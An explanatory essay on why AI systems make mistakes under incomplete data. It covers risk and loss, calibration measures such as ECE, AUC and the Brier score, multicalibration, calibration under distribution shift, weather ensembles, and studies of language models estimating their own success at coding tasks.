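# AI mistakes under incomplete data: estimating the risk of error, acting cautiously and learning from experience

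## How incomplete data leads to mistakes

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. Engineers collect many cases, and a training procedure adjusts the software until its outputs fit them. The result, called a model, can then handle new cases. Its output for a case is called a prediction, even when it is not about the future. Predictions can include "this tissue contains a tumour" or the next word of a sentence.

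Every model has incomplete information about both the case it is handling and the world, so every model sometimes makes mistakes. People often argue that these mistakes are tolerable because a system can estimate how likely they are, act more carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences, and make fewer of them as it gains experience. A medical example helps explain the few technical terms this argument uses.

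### Loss, risk and confidence

A hospital might use a model to estimate the probability that a patient has a certain disease, based on a scan and any test results on file. Some patients are missing a blood test result. If the model outputs 20% for one of them, someone has to decide whether to send the patient home or order a follow-up examination.

Counting errors is a poor way to choose between actions because it ignores how bad each error is. *TRUST* (Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) uses screening records from Newfoundland and Labrador for a mammogram-reading model. The records cover 5,997 cases, of which 149 had cancer. A program that always answered "no cancer" would be right in 97.5% of cases but miss every cancer. A loss is a number for how bad an outcome is. Suppose a missed disease has a loss of 10, a needless follow-up has a loss of 1, and a patient has a 20% chance of disease.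 Risk is the expected loss, calculated by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. Sending the patient home carries a risk of 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the follow-up carries a risk of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The follow-up is the better choice even though the patient is probably healthy. The stakes of the decision are the size of its possible losses, and they would be higher for a deadlier disease.

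A system's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer being right. If a model estimates a 20% chance of disease and has to answer yes or no, it should answer "no" with 80% confidence. Such figures are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that about a fifth of the patients given a 20% chance of disease have it. Some models produce numbers between 0 and 1 that are not calibrated probabilities. Shafie and colleagues trained their model on batches that balanced cancer and non-cancer images, a mix very different from that in a clinic, so they treat its outputs as scores rather than probabilities of cancer.

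Statisticians also distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove, from aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain because the outcome itself varies. A coin toss is the usual example of aleatoric uncertainty, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that anyone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict the result better than chance. The distinction therefore depends on what the analyst treats as knowable.

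### Four ways for data to be incomplete

A model can make mistakes because a measurement is missing from the case at hand, such as a blood test. Suppose 1,000 patients have scans and records that look the same to the model, and 200 of them have the disease. Since the model cannot tell them apart, it makes the fewest errors by answering "no disease" for all of them, which is wrong 200 times. A larger model or a longer training run does not change that number. Now suppose the hospital runs the blood test. It comes back positive for 250 patients, 180 of them ill, and negative for 750, 20 of them ill. Answering by the test result gives 70 false positives and 20 missed cases, or 90 errors. So 110 of the original 200 errors came from the missing test, although a model without the test could not distinguish them from chance. *JUCAL* (2026) notes more generally that measuring an additional feature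 may reduce uncertainty that further cases of the same kind cannot.

*MEMOIR-VLM* (Gidwani, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses brain scans and cognitive tests to sort people into normal cognition, mild impairment and dementia. Only 39.4% of the 2,363 participants had a usable diffusion scan, which maps the brain's white matter, so the researchers designed the system to run on whatever data were available. Its accuracy, averaged over the three diagnoses, was 66.6% on clinical data alone and 70.1% with diffusion scans added. Among the test participants who had such a scan, the gain was about 7 percentage points, though the uncertainty range ran from almost nothing to 14. Even then, the system did no better than a simple baseline built on the clinical features. The effect of a missing measurement on accuracy depends on what it would have added to the measurements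 already available.

Missing data can also carry information. *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* notes that clinicians measure a value more often when they expect it to be abnormal. The lack of a blood test may therefore mean that a doctor thought the patient looked well. A model can learn to use this pattern, but the pattern stops holding when the hospital changes its policy on who gets the test.

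Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system learned from and those it now meets. Each patient's file may be complete, but the training data can still lack whole kinds of cases. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) compares how well a model separates tumour from normal tissue at three hospitals sharing one type of scanner and at two hospitals that used others. It reports the AUC, the probability that the model scores a random tumour image above a random normal one (0.5 is chance). The AUC fell by about 0.25 at one of the two hospitals and rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the other. By every measure of shift used, the images from both hospitals differed greatly from the reference images, and by one of those measures the hospital where the AUC rose differed twice as much as the other. The size of the change in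 the images therefore did not show whether the model had become less accurate.

More data of the same kind may not help at all. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small construction, which can be illustrated with two hospitals. All the training records come from hospital A, where each label is a fair coin flip. At hospital B, every label equals a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and has no effect at A. However many records a model has from A, its prediction for a label at B remains fifty-fifty, but a single record from B would reveal the bit. The uncertainty is epistemic because it is a lack of knowledge about a fixed fact, yet only data from B can remove it. Whether more data would help therefore depends on which data is meant.

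A lender learns whether the applicants it accepted repay, but not whether the ones it refused would have. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that are observed only in cases that an earlier decision let through. Medical researchers called the problem verification bias long before it was studied in machine learning. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes how estimates of a test's accuracy go wrong when only the patients whom doctors selected for the definitive examination get a definite diagnosis.

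An example from *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026), adapted here to lending, shows how badly incomplete data can mislead. Suppose a lender accepts 250 of 1,000 applicants who look alike on paper, and 125 of the 250 repay. In the lender's records, the crude predictors "everyone defaults" and "everyone repays" are each wrong half the time. If all 750 refused applicants would have defaulted, "everyone defaults" is wrong for 125 of the 1,000 and "everyone repays" for 875. If all 750 would have repaid, these figures are reversed. More loans under the same policy would not show which predictor is better. Mansouri proposes assuming a limit on how far the hidden outcomes can differ from the observed ones. If the odds of repayment among the refused are between half and double those among the accepted, between 250 and 500 of the refused would have repaid, and "everyone defaults" is wrong for 375 to 625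 applicants. That range is still wide, and the limit has to come from outside the loan records. The effect is significant in practice. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports research in which tests of lending algorithms on approved applicants systematically misrepresented the algorithms' accuracy for all applicants. A lender that wrongly refuses some group also never sees the repayments that would show it was wrong.

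The last gap is in what the system knows about people's preferences. The scan example assumed a loss of 10 for a missed disease and 1 for a needless examination. If this patient dreads invasive follow-ups, so that a missed disease is only three times as bad as a needless examination, sending the patient home has a risk of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, against 0.8 for the follow-up. Sending the patient home is then the better decision, even though the scan and the disease are the same. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that when a system makes up an answer, a wrong expansion of an acronym does little harm, but a wrong figure for the capacity of an elevator may do a lot. They add that people rarely tell a language model (a system trained to predict text and then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks)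 how sure it should be before it answers.

### Facts that occur once

The example of the 200 look-alike patients shows that some errors are unavoidable. For language models, Kalai and colleagues prove that there is a minimum rate of hallucinations, or plausible but false statements, which one can calculate from the training data. Their result applies to pretrained models, which have learned to predict text and have had no further training.

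Suppose a model's training data contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people who appear only once. A statement picked at random has a 20% chance of being the only one about its subject, in which case it would be new to someone who had read only the other 999. The next statement from the same source should therefore also have about a 20% chance of being new. This is Alan Turing's estimate of the missing mass, the total probability of everything that a sample has not yet shown. When a question falls in that missing 20%, the training data doesn't contain the answer, and a guess among 365 dates is right about once in 365 tries. But a model that faithfully imitates its training text gives dates for unfamiliar people as often as the text does, so it is wrong on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

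The theorem has correction terms. With s for the share of training examples whose question occurs exactly once with an answer, and N for the number of training examples, the error rate is, with probability at least 99%, no lower than

s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where 364 is the number of wrong dates and δ measures miscalibration. For s = 20% and a hundred million examples this comes to 18%, less δ. For one million examples it is under 8%, so the round figure of 20% is an approximation for very large collections. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated method errs on barely more than s, which means that nobody can raise the floor by much.

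This result rests on several assumptions. The training data contain no falsehoods, the questions in use come from the same distribution as those in training, and each question has many wrong answers but only one way to write the right one. Kalai and colleagues expect that errors in the training text, a different mix of questions or several wordings for one fact would raise the error rate, so dropping these assumptions mostly strengthens the result. Two other assumptions matter more because dropping them can lower the error rate. The first is that the facts are arbitrary, as if someone had drawn each answer at random, independently of the others. The second is that the model is calibrated in a weak sense, meaning that the answers to which it gives more than a small threshold probability make up the same share of its output as of the training text.

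Many facts are not arbitrary. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) contrast the publication year of a novel, which has to be in a model's training data, with the inequality 2.345754 < 8.754, which follows from a rule even if nobody ever wrote it down. Other statements fall between the two, because patterns in the data make them likely but not certain. If each statement a model produces that was not in its training data is true with probability γ, it produces γ/(1 − γ) true ones for every false one, which is one at 50% and nine at 90%. The scan model's predictions are of this intermediate kind. Today's patient was not in its training data, but many similar patients were, so the birthday theorem does not set a minimum error rate for it.

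Experiments also show a link between rare facts and errors. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested an earlier form of the bound, which Kalai and Vempala had proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They trained very simple language models on facts about films and varied the share of facts that occurred once. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, hallucinations rose from about 0 to about 50% of the output. Based on the share alone, one would expect twice as many, but the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Miao and Kearns then made models miscalibrated on purpose by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, and cut hallucinations by up to 40%.

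Abstention, which means declining to answer or passing the decision to someone else, is a cleaner way to avoid errors. The theorem counts "I don't know" as a valid response, so a model that answers about the people it has read about and abstains on everyone else makes no errors. This is consistent with the theorem's floor on the error rate, because the model says "I don't know" exactly where the training text would have given a date, which makes its δ about 20 points and lowers the floor to zero. The model is miscalibrated only as an imitation of the text, since "I don't know" accurately reports what it knows.

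The gap in the data is unavoidable, but a model can avoid a false statement by declining to answer. Models vary a good deal in how often they do this. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models from that year on a set of short factual questions. o4-mini declined 1% of them, got 24% right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The second model made about a third as many errors with accuracy only two points lower, though it was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered. A test that gives no credit for abstaining would still rank it lower. Hallucination also has causes other than missing facts. Language models invent references to books and articles even though such titles tend to appear in many places, and Kalai and colleagues suspect that the cause is the way a network stores them.

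### The argument in premises

In the scan example, abstaining means handing the patient to a doctor, who can order the missing blood test. More generally, Servajean and Servajean (2026) argue in *Measuring the metacognition of AI* that when uncertainty and risk are both high, it is often best to suspend judgment and collect more data. They also argue that even slight uncertainty about a catastrophe can justify an option that is less certain to work but does less harm if it fails. The full argument adds the hope that systems learn from experience.

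1. Some mistakes are unavoidable for a system that acts on incomplete data.
2. The system can estimate how likely its mistakes are and how much they would cost.
3. The estimate can guide caution, so that the system takes fewer chances when more is at stake.
4. Experience makes repeats of a mistake rarer.

Conclusion: mistakes under incomplete data stay tolerable.

The claim that some mistakes are unavoidable is the easiest of these premises to defend, but it supports the conclusion least, since on its own it is a reason to worry. The conclusion depends mainly on the other premises, and each kind of incompleteness makes at least one of them harder to satisfy. An estimate of the chance of error that was sound at one hospital may be wrong at another that uses a different scanner. Estimating how harmful an error would be requires knowing what the patient cares about, which no scan shows. Acting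 cautiously requires a safer option, such as the follow-up examination. Learning requires seeing the outcome, and the lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

A reasonable definition of "tolerable" is that the total risk stays below what the people who bear it would accept. Making mistakes rarer is then not enough, because it matters which mistakes become rarer. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of an error with a loss of 10 and, separately, a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error with a loss of 1,000,000. Its risk is 1 + 100 = 101. If experience makes only the common error ten times rarer, about 90% of the mistakes will disappear, but the risk will fall only to 100.1.

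## Calibration: when a stated chance of error is correct

The argument depends on a system that can estimate how likely it is to be wrong. A single case cannot test such an estimate. If a model gives a patient a 20% chance of disease, the patient either has the disease or does not, and neither result shows that the estimate was wrong. To test the estimate, we have to check whether about 20% of all the patients given that figure have the disease.

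Let r be the chance of error that a system states for an answer. The system is calibrated if, for every value of r that it uses,

P(answer is wrong | stated chance of error is r) = r

Confidence is 1 − r, so a stated 10% chance of error is the same as 90% confidence.

Calibration is different from accuracy. A system that is wrong nine times in ten, and states a 90% chance of error every time, is perfectly calibrated. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a less extreme example among programs that classify satellite images. Those built on trained neural networks were right about 84% of the time. A baseline built on random image filters was right 74% of the time but was about as well calibrated.

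### Three forecasters

Calibration also differs from discrimination, which is how well the stated chances separate wrong answers from right ones. Suppose 30 of 100 answers are wrong, and three people estimate the chance of error for each answer.

Ann and Ben each estimate the chance of error for the same 100 answers, 30 of which are wrong. Ann gives every answer a 30% chance of error. Ben gives 60 answers a 10% chance, and 6 of them are wrong. He gives the other 40 a 60% chance, and 24 of them are wrong. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's estimates help a reader choose which answers to check. A reader with time to check 40 answers would find 24 of the 30 errors by checking the ones Ben rated at 60%, but only about 12 using Ann's estimates, because the reader would have to pick at random.

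Cleo states a 1% chance of error for each wrong answer and 0% for each right one. Servajean and Servajean use much the same example, with confidence of 99% and 100%. Cleo's figures perfectly separate wrong answers from right ones, but anyone who took them as probabilities would expect almost no errors.

| | Expected calibration error | Area under the ROC curve | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
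| Ben | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Cleo | 0.297 | 1.00 | 0.294 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common measure of calibration. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by their stated chance of error, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |w_b − r_b|

Here N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, w_b is the share of those that are wrong, and r_b is their average stated chance of error. All of Cleo's figures fall in the lowest bin, where the average stated chance of error is 0.3% but 30% of the answers are wrong, so the ECE is 0.297.

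ECE does not measure discrimination, which is why Ann and Ben tie. Opposite calibration errors within a bin can also cancel. If answers with a stated 1% chance of error are wrong 9% of the time, and equally many answers with a stated 9% chance are wrong 1% of the time, the bin shows no gap. Small samples, by contrast, inflate ECE. Ten answers that each have a true 30% chance of error include exactly three wrong ones only 27% of the time, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster usually shows a gap. For these reasons, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats ECE as a secondary check and relies mainly on the Brier score and a logarithmic score, both described below.

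The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures discrimination. The curve shows, for every possible cut-off, what share of the errors a checker would catch and what share of the right answers the checker would flag needlessly. The area under it equals the chance that a random wrong answer has a higher stated chance of error than a random right one, counting ties as half:

AUC = (pairs in the correct order + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

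Ben's figures give 30 × 70 = 2,100 pairs of a wrong and a right answer. The wrong answer has the higher figure in 24 × 54 = 1,296 pairs, and 708 pairs are ties, each counted as half, so the AUC is (1,296 + 354) / 2,100 = 0.79.

AUC depends only on the order of the stated probabilities, so it can be high even when the probabilities themselves are useless. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) tested Qwen3Guard, a small model that screens text for safety, on a set of prompts, half of which were attempts to hijack a language model. Its AUC was 0.97 and its ECE was 0.47. AUC is also hard to compare between systems. Servajean and Servajean point out that a system that is better at the task itself has more information for judging its own answers, so a higher AUC may not reflect more skill at judging them.

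### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated chance of error and what happened, so lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (r_i − y_i)²

where y_i is 1 if answer i is wrong and 0 if it is right. Ann scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Ben scores (6 × 0.9² + 54 × 0.1² + 24 × 0.4² + 16 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.15.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) writes the score as uncertainty − resolution + reliability. Uncertainty depends only on the overall error rate and is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for all three forecasters. Resolution is credit for sorting the answers into groups with different error rates, and Ben's is 0.06. Reliability, despite its name, is a penalty for miscalibration. Cleo has the maximum resolution of 0.21 but a reliability penalty of 0.294, so Cleo's score is worse than Ann's.

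Now suppose that someone believes an answer is wrong with probability q, and states r. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r²
= (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on r, and the squared term is smallest when r = q, so it is best to state one's true belief. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Many natural-looking scores lack it. If the penalty were the distance between r and y, someone who believed 30% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for stating 30% but only 0.30 for stating 0%, and would do better to exaggerate. ECE is not proper either, since Ben could ignore everything he knows, copy Ann, and keep a perfect score.

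The Brier score barely penalizes a forecaster for ignoring rare errors, which can account for most of the risk. In the earlier example, an error had a chance of 1 in 10,000 and a loss of 1,000,000. A forecaster who rounds that chance down to zero worsens the expected Brier score by only (1/10,000)², or one part in a hundred million, but leaves out 100 of the 101 units of risk. The logarithmic score, or log loss, is also proper and penalizes this rounding much more heavily. It is −ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the penalty is infinite if an event the forecaster called impossible happens. However, Ovadia and colleagues note that this score can put too much weight on very small probabilities.

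### Calibrated overall, wrong for a group

Calibration is a property of averages, so a calibrated model can still be far off for a particular group. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 5% chance of disease, and 50 of them have it. With the earlier losses of 10 for a missed disease and 1 for a needless follow-up, the risk is 0.5 for sending a patient home and 0.95 for a follow-up, so all 1,000 go home. But 100 of these patients belong to a group in which the disease looks different on a scan, and 30 of those 100 are ill. For this group, the risk is 3 for going home and only 0.7 for a follow-up, so all 100 should have had the follow-up, even though the model is calibrated over the full 1,000.

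Measures of calibration over a whole population often seem to miss miscalibration within groups. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) compared overall and group measures on two standard data sets, one of them a US census survey, and found that in most cases the group measure revealed miscalibration that the overall measure had missed.

Calibrating the model separately for each large group does not fully solve the problem. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender that gives every member of a poor community the community's average chance of repaying. This figure is calibrated within the community, but using it shuts out the members who would have repaid. The paper proposes multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group in a large collection of possibly overlapping groups. Formally, for each group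 S in the collection and each predicted value v, the true average among the members of S who receive v must lie within a small tolerance α of v. The collection might contain every group that four recorded attributes can pick out. It cannot contain every conceivable group, because some consist of one person, and calibration within those would require perfect prediction.

Others have asked instead that people with the same outcome get the same prediction on average, whatever group they belong to. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues respond with an example of two cities. In one, the forecast gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on eight of them. In the other, it gives a 20% chance on each of ten days, and it rains on two. The mayor of the rainy city could complain that its sunny days were given a much higher chance of rain than the other city's sunny days. But nobody could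 have known in advance which days would be sunny. Except in special cases, no predictor can meet this demand and also be calibrated within each group.

Multicalibration needs more data than ordinary calibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that when the collection of groups can grow as ε shrinks, the number of examples needed for an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε³ rather than 1/ε². Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes about 1,000 times as much data instead of 100 times. For a fixed collection, the number grows as 1/ε², but the simple method can still need a lot of data, since ten overlapping groups can split a population into 1,024 cells and it has to estimate a rate in each.

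The method works in practice when data are plentiful. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that Meta uses in hundreds of models, which together make over a million predictions a second. Earlier methods required engineers to list the groups by hand. MCGrad instead uses decision trees to search the recorded features and the model's own prediction for regions where the predictions are off. It corrects them and repeats until results on held-out data stop improving. In live tests it beat a standard correction on 24 of 27 models, and on another company platform it improved ECE for 86% of more than 120 models. However, it can only find groups that the recorded features describe. A smaller organisation may also get worse results by setting data aside for this step. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites benchmarks on which ordinary calibration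 methods gave better results within groups than a separate multicalibration step did.

### Correcting probabilities after training

Engineers usually correct a model's probabilities using held-out cases, which are labelled cases that they kept out of training. The simplest method is temperature scaling. A neural network computes a raw score z_k for each possible answer k and converts the scores into probabilities:

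p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The temperature T is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities less extreme. If two answers score 2 and 0, the top answer gets a probability of 88% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 2. Engineers pick the T that gives the lowest log loss on the held-out cases. Changing T does not change which answer ranks first, so accuracy stays the same.

Isotonic regression is more flexible but requires more held-out cases. It replaces each stated probability with the frequency observed in those cases, but never gives a higher stated probability a lower corrected value. Suppose 66 of 100 answers with 70% confidence are right, but only 60 of 100 answers with 80% confidence. Correcting each group separately would break this rule, so the method pools them and assigns all 200 answers 63%. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) warns that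 any correction of this kind needs a fresh, representative held-out set, and that too small a set can make the resulting guarantee meaningless.

Such a correction could repair Cleo's figures completely by changing 1% to 100%. It could not separate Ann's right answers from her wrong ones, because she gave them all the same number.

Bayesian averaging changes the prediction itself. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters θ, and many different settings of θ may fit the training data D about equally well. Instead of choosing one, the Bayesian method averages the predictions of all of them, weighting each setting by how plausible the data make it:

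p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so engineers approximate it. One method, called an ensemble, averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting points. Another method, dropout, takes less computation because it runs a single network several times, switching off random parts each time.

Disagreement between the networks is a sign of epistemic uncertainty. If two networks both give 50%, they both predict that either outcome is equally likely. If one gives 5% and the other 95%, the average is still 50%, but more data could show which is right. Agreement is weaker evidence that epistemic uncertainty is absent. In Young's example of two hospitals, networks that had learned hospital A's coin flips would all give 50% at hospital B, although a single record from B would remove the uncertainty.

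### What happens when the data change

A correction fitted to held-out cases relies on new cases resembling them. Ovadia and colleagues tested this in 2019 by distorting photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five strengths each. With temperature scaling, ECE stayed low under mild distortion but rose sharply as the distortion grew. On advertising data that the researchers had altered, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no correction. Ensembles did best on most measures, and five networks were enough for most of the benefit, but every method got worse as the shift increased.

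Later work confirms much of this and adds partial remedies. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as a new scanner or a different region. Ensembles were again among the most effective methods. For single models, adding unrelated pictures of textures to the held-out set, about a tenth of its size, helped, apparently whatever the task. But better calibration on shifted data often meant worse calibration on familiar data, and the texture pictures often made calibration worse for ensembles.

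Lehmann and colleagues found worse results when they tested 16 image classifiers, 15 of them built on pretrained networks, on satellite images with simulated cloud, sensor noise or blur. Under medium cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and almost every model became overconfident. Temperature scaling left the ECE of the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images at 0.40. The researchers had fitted T to clear images, and the method does not adjust it when clouds appear. Ensembles helped only a little, and one network's ensemble made calibration worse under the heaviest cloud. Replacing the last layer with a Gaussian process (a model that represents uncertainty directly) roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

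The two studies disagree less about ensembles than they seem to. Roschewitz and colleagues combined separately trained whole networks. Lehmann and colleagues trained five simple final layers on top of one shared network, so the ensemble members probably shared most of that network's blind spots. Lehmann and colleagues also used simulated clouds and did not retrain the underlying networks.

Two of their other results are harder to dismiss. Discrimination got worse along with calibration, as discarding the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy on clear images, but the gain shrank towards zero as image quality fell. The ranking of the 16 classifiers by calibration on clear images also had almost no relation to their ranking under medium cloud, so a buyer could not have used ordinary test results to choose the safest one. Messoudi and Mansar found that calibration can also differ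 widely between tasks. The decision model Jev, whose maker advertises calibrated probabilities, had an ECE of 0.03 on one content-moderation data set and 0.29 when judging which documents were relevant to a query.

### Weather forecasting, the favourable case

Calibration can be very good when conditions are right, as they can be in weather forecasting. Weather services run many slightly different forecasts of the same days, called an ensemble, and calculate probabilities from the results. If 15 of 50 runs show rain in Paris on Friday, the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has long done this with a physics-based model, and now also runs an AI ensemble, AIFS ENS. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, report that it improves on the physics-based ensemble by up to 25%, though it does worse on some variables, including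 wind speed near the ground.

Developers trained AIFS ENS on a proper scoring rule, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For a quantity such as temperature, it applies the Brier score to the question "will the value be at most x?" for every possible x:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

where F(x) is the forecast probability, y is the value that occurs, and the bracket equals 1 if y ≤ x and 0 otherwise. The choice of training score seems to matter. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) compares two AI ensembles for regional weather. The one trained by diffusion, a method that learns to remove noise from data, was overconfident for many variables, and the one trained on CRPS was much closer to calibrated.

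*Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) reports results for a small AI weather ensemble from November 2026. The ensemble's CRPS for 2022 was better than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 96% of 570 combinations of variable and forecast length. In a calibrated ensemble, the spread of the runs should match the typical error of their average, giving a spread-to-error ratio of 1. Sonny-ENS's ratio averaged 0.99 over the first ten days. The comparison with ECMWF somewhat favours Sonny-ENS, because it started from a reconstruction of past weather that forecasters do not have in real time. When it started from data available in real time, its CRPS was 9 to 14% worse on the first day, but less than 1.5% worse after day ten.

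The forecasts stayed calibrated even as they became less informative. Cheon compared the ensemble's predicted chances of unusually high temperatures (the top 5% for the place and month) with those of a forecaster who always gives 5%. The ensemble's Brier score was 70% lower one day ahead, 48% lower at five days and 24% lower at ten. For comparison, Ben's score is 29% lower than Ann's. At longer lead times, a good weather forecast therefore goes from being better than Ben's to being closer to Ann's, and its stated chances move closer to the usual 5%.

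Few other fields get feedback as good as weather forecasting does. ECMWF runs AIFS ENS four times a day for the whole globe, and the forecasts reach only 15 days ahead, so forecasters can soon check them against the actual weather. They also see nearly all the outcomes, whatever they predicted, whereas a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Nor does a forecast change the weather, while a doctor who acts on a predicted illness may prevent it.

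Even so, calibration needs upkeep. Lang and Magnusson found that the spread of AIFS ENS was too wide for a range of upper-air variables, probably because it takes its starting variations from the physics-based ensemble, whose errors are larger. ECMWF then prepared an upgrade of the physics-based system that supplies the AI model's starting data, and found that the existing AIFS ENS did worse on the new data. The centre had caused this distribution shift itself, so its engineers knew about the change in advance. They trained a second version of AIFS ENS partly on data from the upgraded system, and switched to the new versions of both systems on the same day, 12 May 2026.

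## How well language models predict their own mistakes

A language model produces text, whereas a weather model produces probabilities directly. Researchers therefore have to choose which number to treat as a language model's confidence before they can check its calibration. They use five kinds of number, which can differ widely for the same answer.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

The cheapest figure comes from token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives the probability of the whole answer:

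p(answer | question) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × …

Multiplying token probabilities gives a long answer a low figure simply because it is long. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that researchers often correct for this by taking the T-th root of the product for an answer of T tokens. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36 before the correction and 0.71 after it. Both figures measure how likely the model was to produce that wording, not how likely the answer is to be true. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" split the probability even though they mean the same thing. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter. Token probabilities need no extra computation, but many companies do not reveal them.

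Another method is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and record the probability of the token "true". This takes one more short call to the model and measures its assessment of the answer, however the answer is worded. However, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that models trained to follow instructions are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

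Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage works with any language model and uses only a few tokens. The request can come before the model answers, which tests whether it can predict its own ability, or afterwards. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that the percentage may reflect a learned way of talking rather than internal uncertainty.

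Researchers can also ask the same question many times and measure how far the answers agree. Semantic entropy does this after grouping the answers by meaning:

H = −Σ p_m ln p_m

where p_m is the share of answers with meaning m. If seven of ten answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne, H is 0.80. If all ten agree, H is 0. Grouping by meaning solves the wording problem, but ten answers cost ten times as much as one. The method also misses any error that the model makes every time.

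A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Researchers train it on cases with known outcomes to predict whether the model will succeed. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) built probes for three open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, and tested them on programming and database tasks. The probes predicted success better than measures based on the generated text, and needed neither extra prompts nor repeated runs. However, probes require access to the model's internals, and because they learn from labelled cases, they too can be less accurate when new cases differ from the training cases.

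### Predicting success at coding tasks

Researchers often study commercial models by asking them to state their confidence as a percentage, because this requires only text output and far less computation than generating repeated answers. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) used this method in three experiments, in which the newest models were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

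In the first experiment, researchers gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 Python tasks and asked them to estimate their chance of solving each one in a single attempt. The researchers warned the models in the prompt that predicting success and then failing would be a very serious mistake. Each model then attempted the tasks separately. Some of these models can reason in hidden text before replying, so the researchers switched this reasoning off to keep them from solving a task before making the prediction.

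Every model overestimated its success rate, but most ranked the tasks better than chance: they tended to give higher estimates of success to tasks they went on to solve. In the Llama and GPT families, more capable models were no better calibrated than weaker ones. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell steadily with capability and more capable models seemed to rank the tasks better, although most Claude models still ranked them less well than several Llama and GPT models.

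In the second experiment, a model received nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 for a correct program and costing $1 for an incorrect one. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. The prompt included earlier contracts, their results and an instruction to keep past failures in mind. The researchers drew the tasks from 271 that all the models then in the study had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, and used all 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, and a model with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

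Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept fewer contracts, taking only about half by the fifth one, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable. Their ability to tell solvable from unsolvable tasks improved only slightly, so most of the gain came from declining contracts more often.

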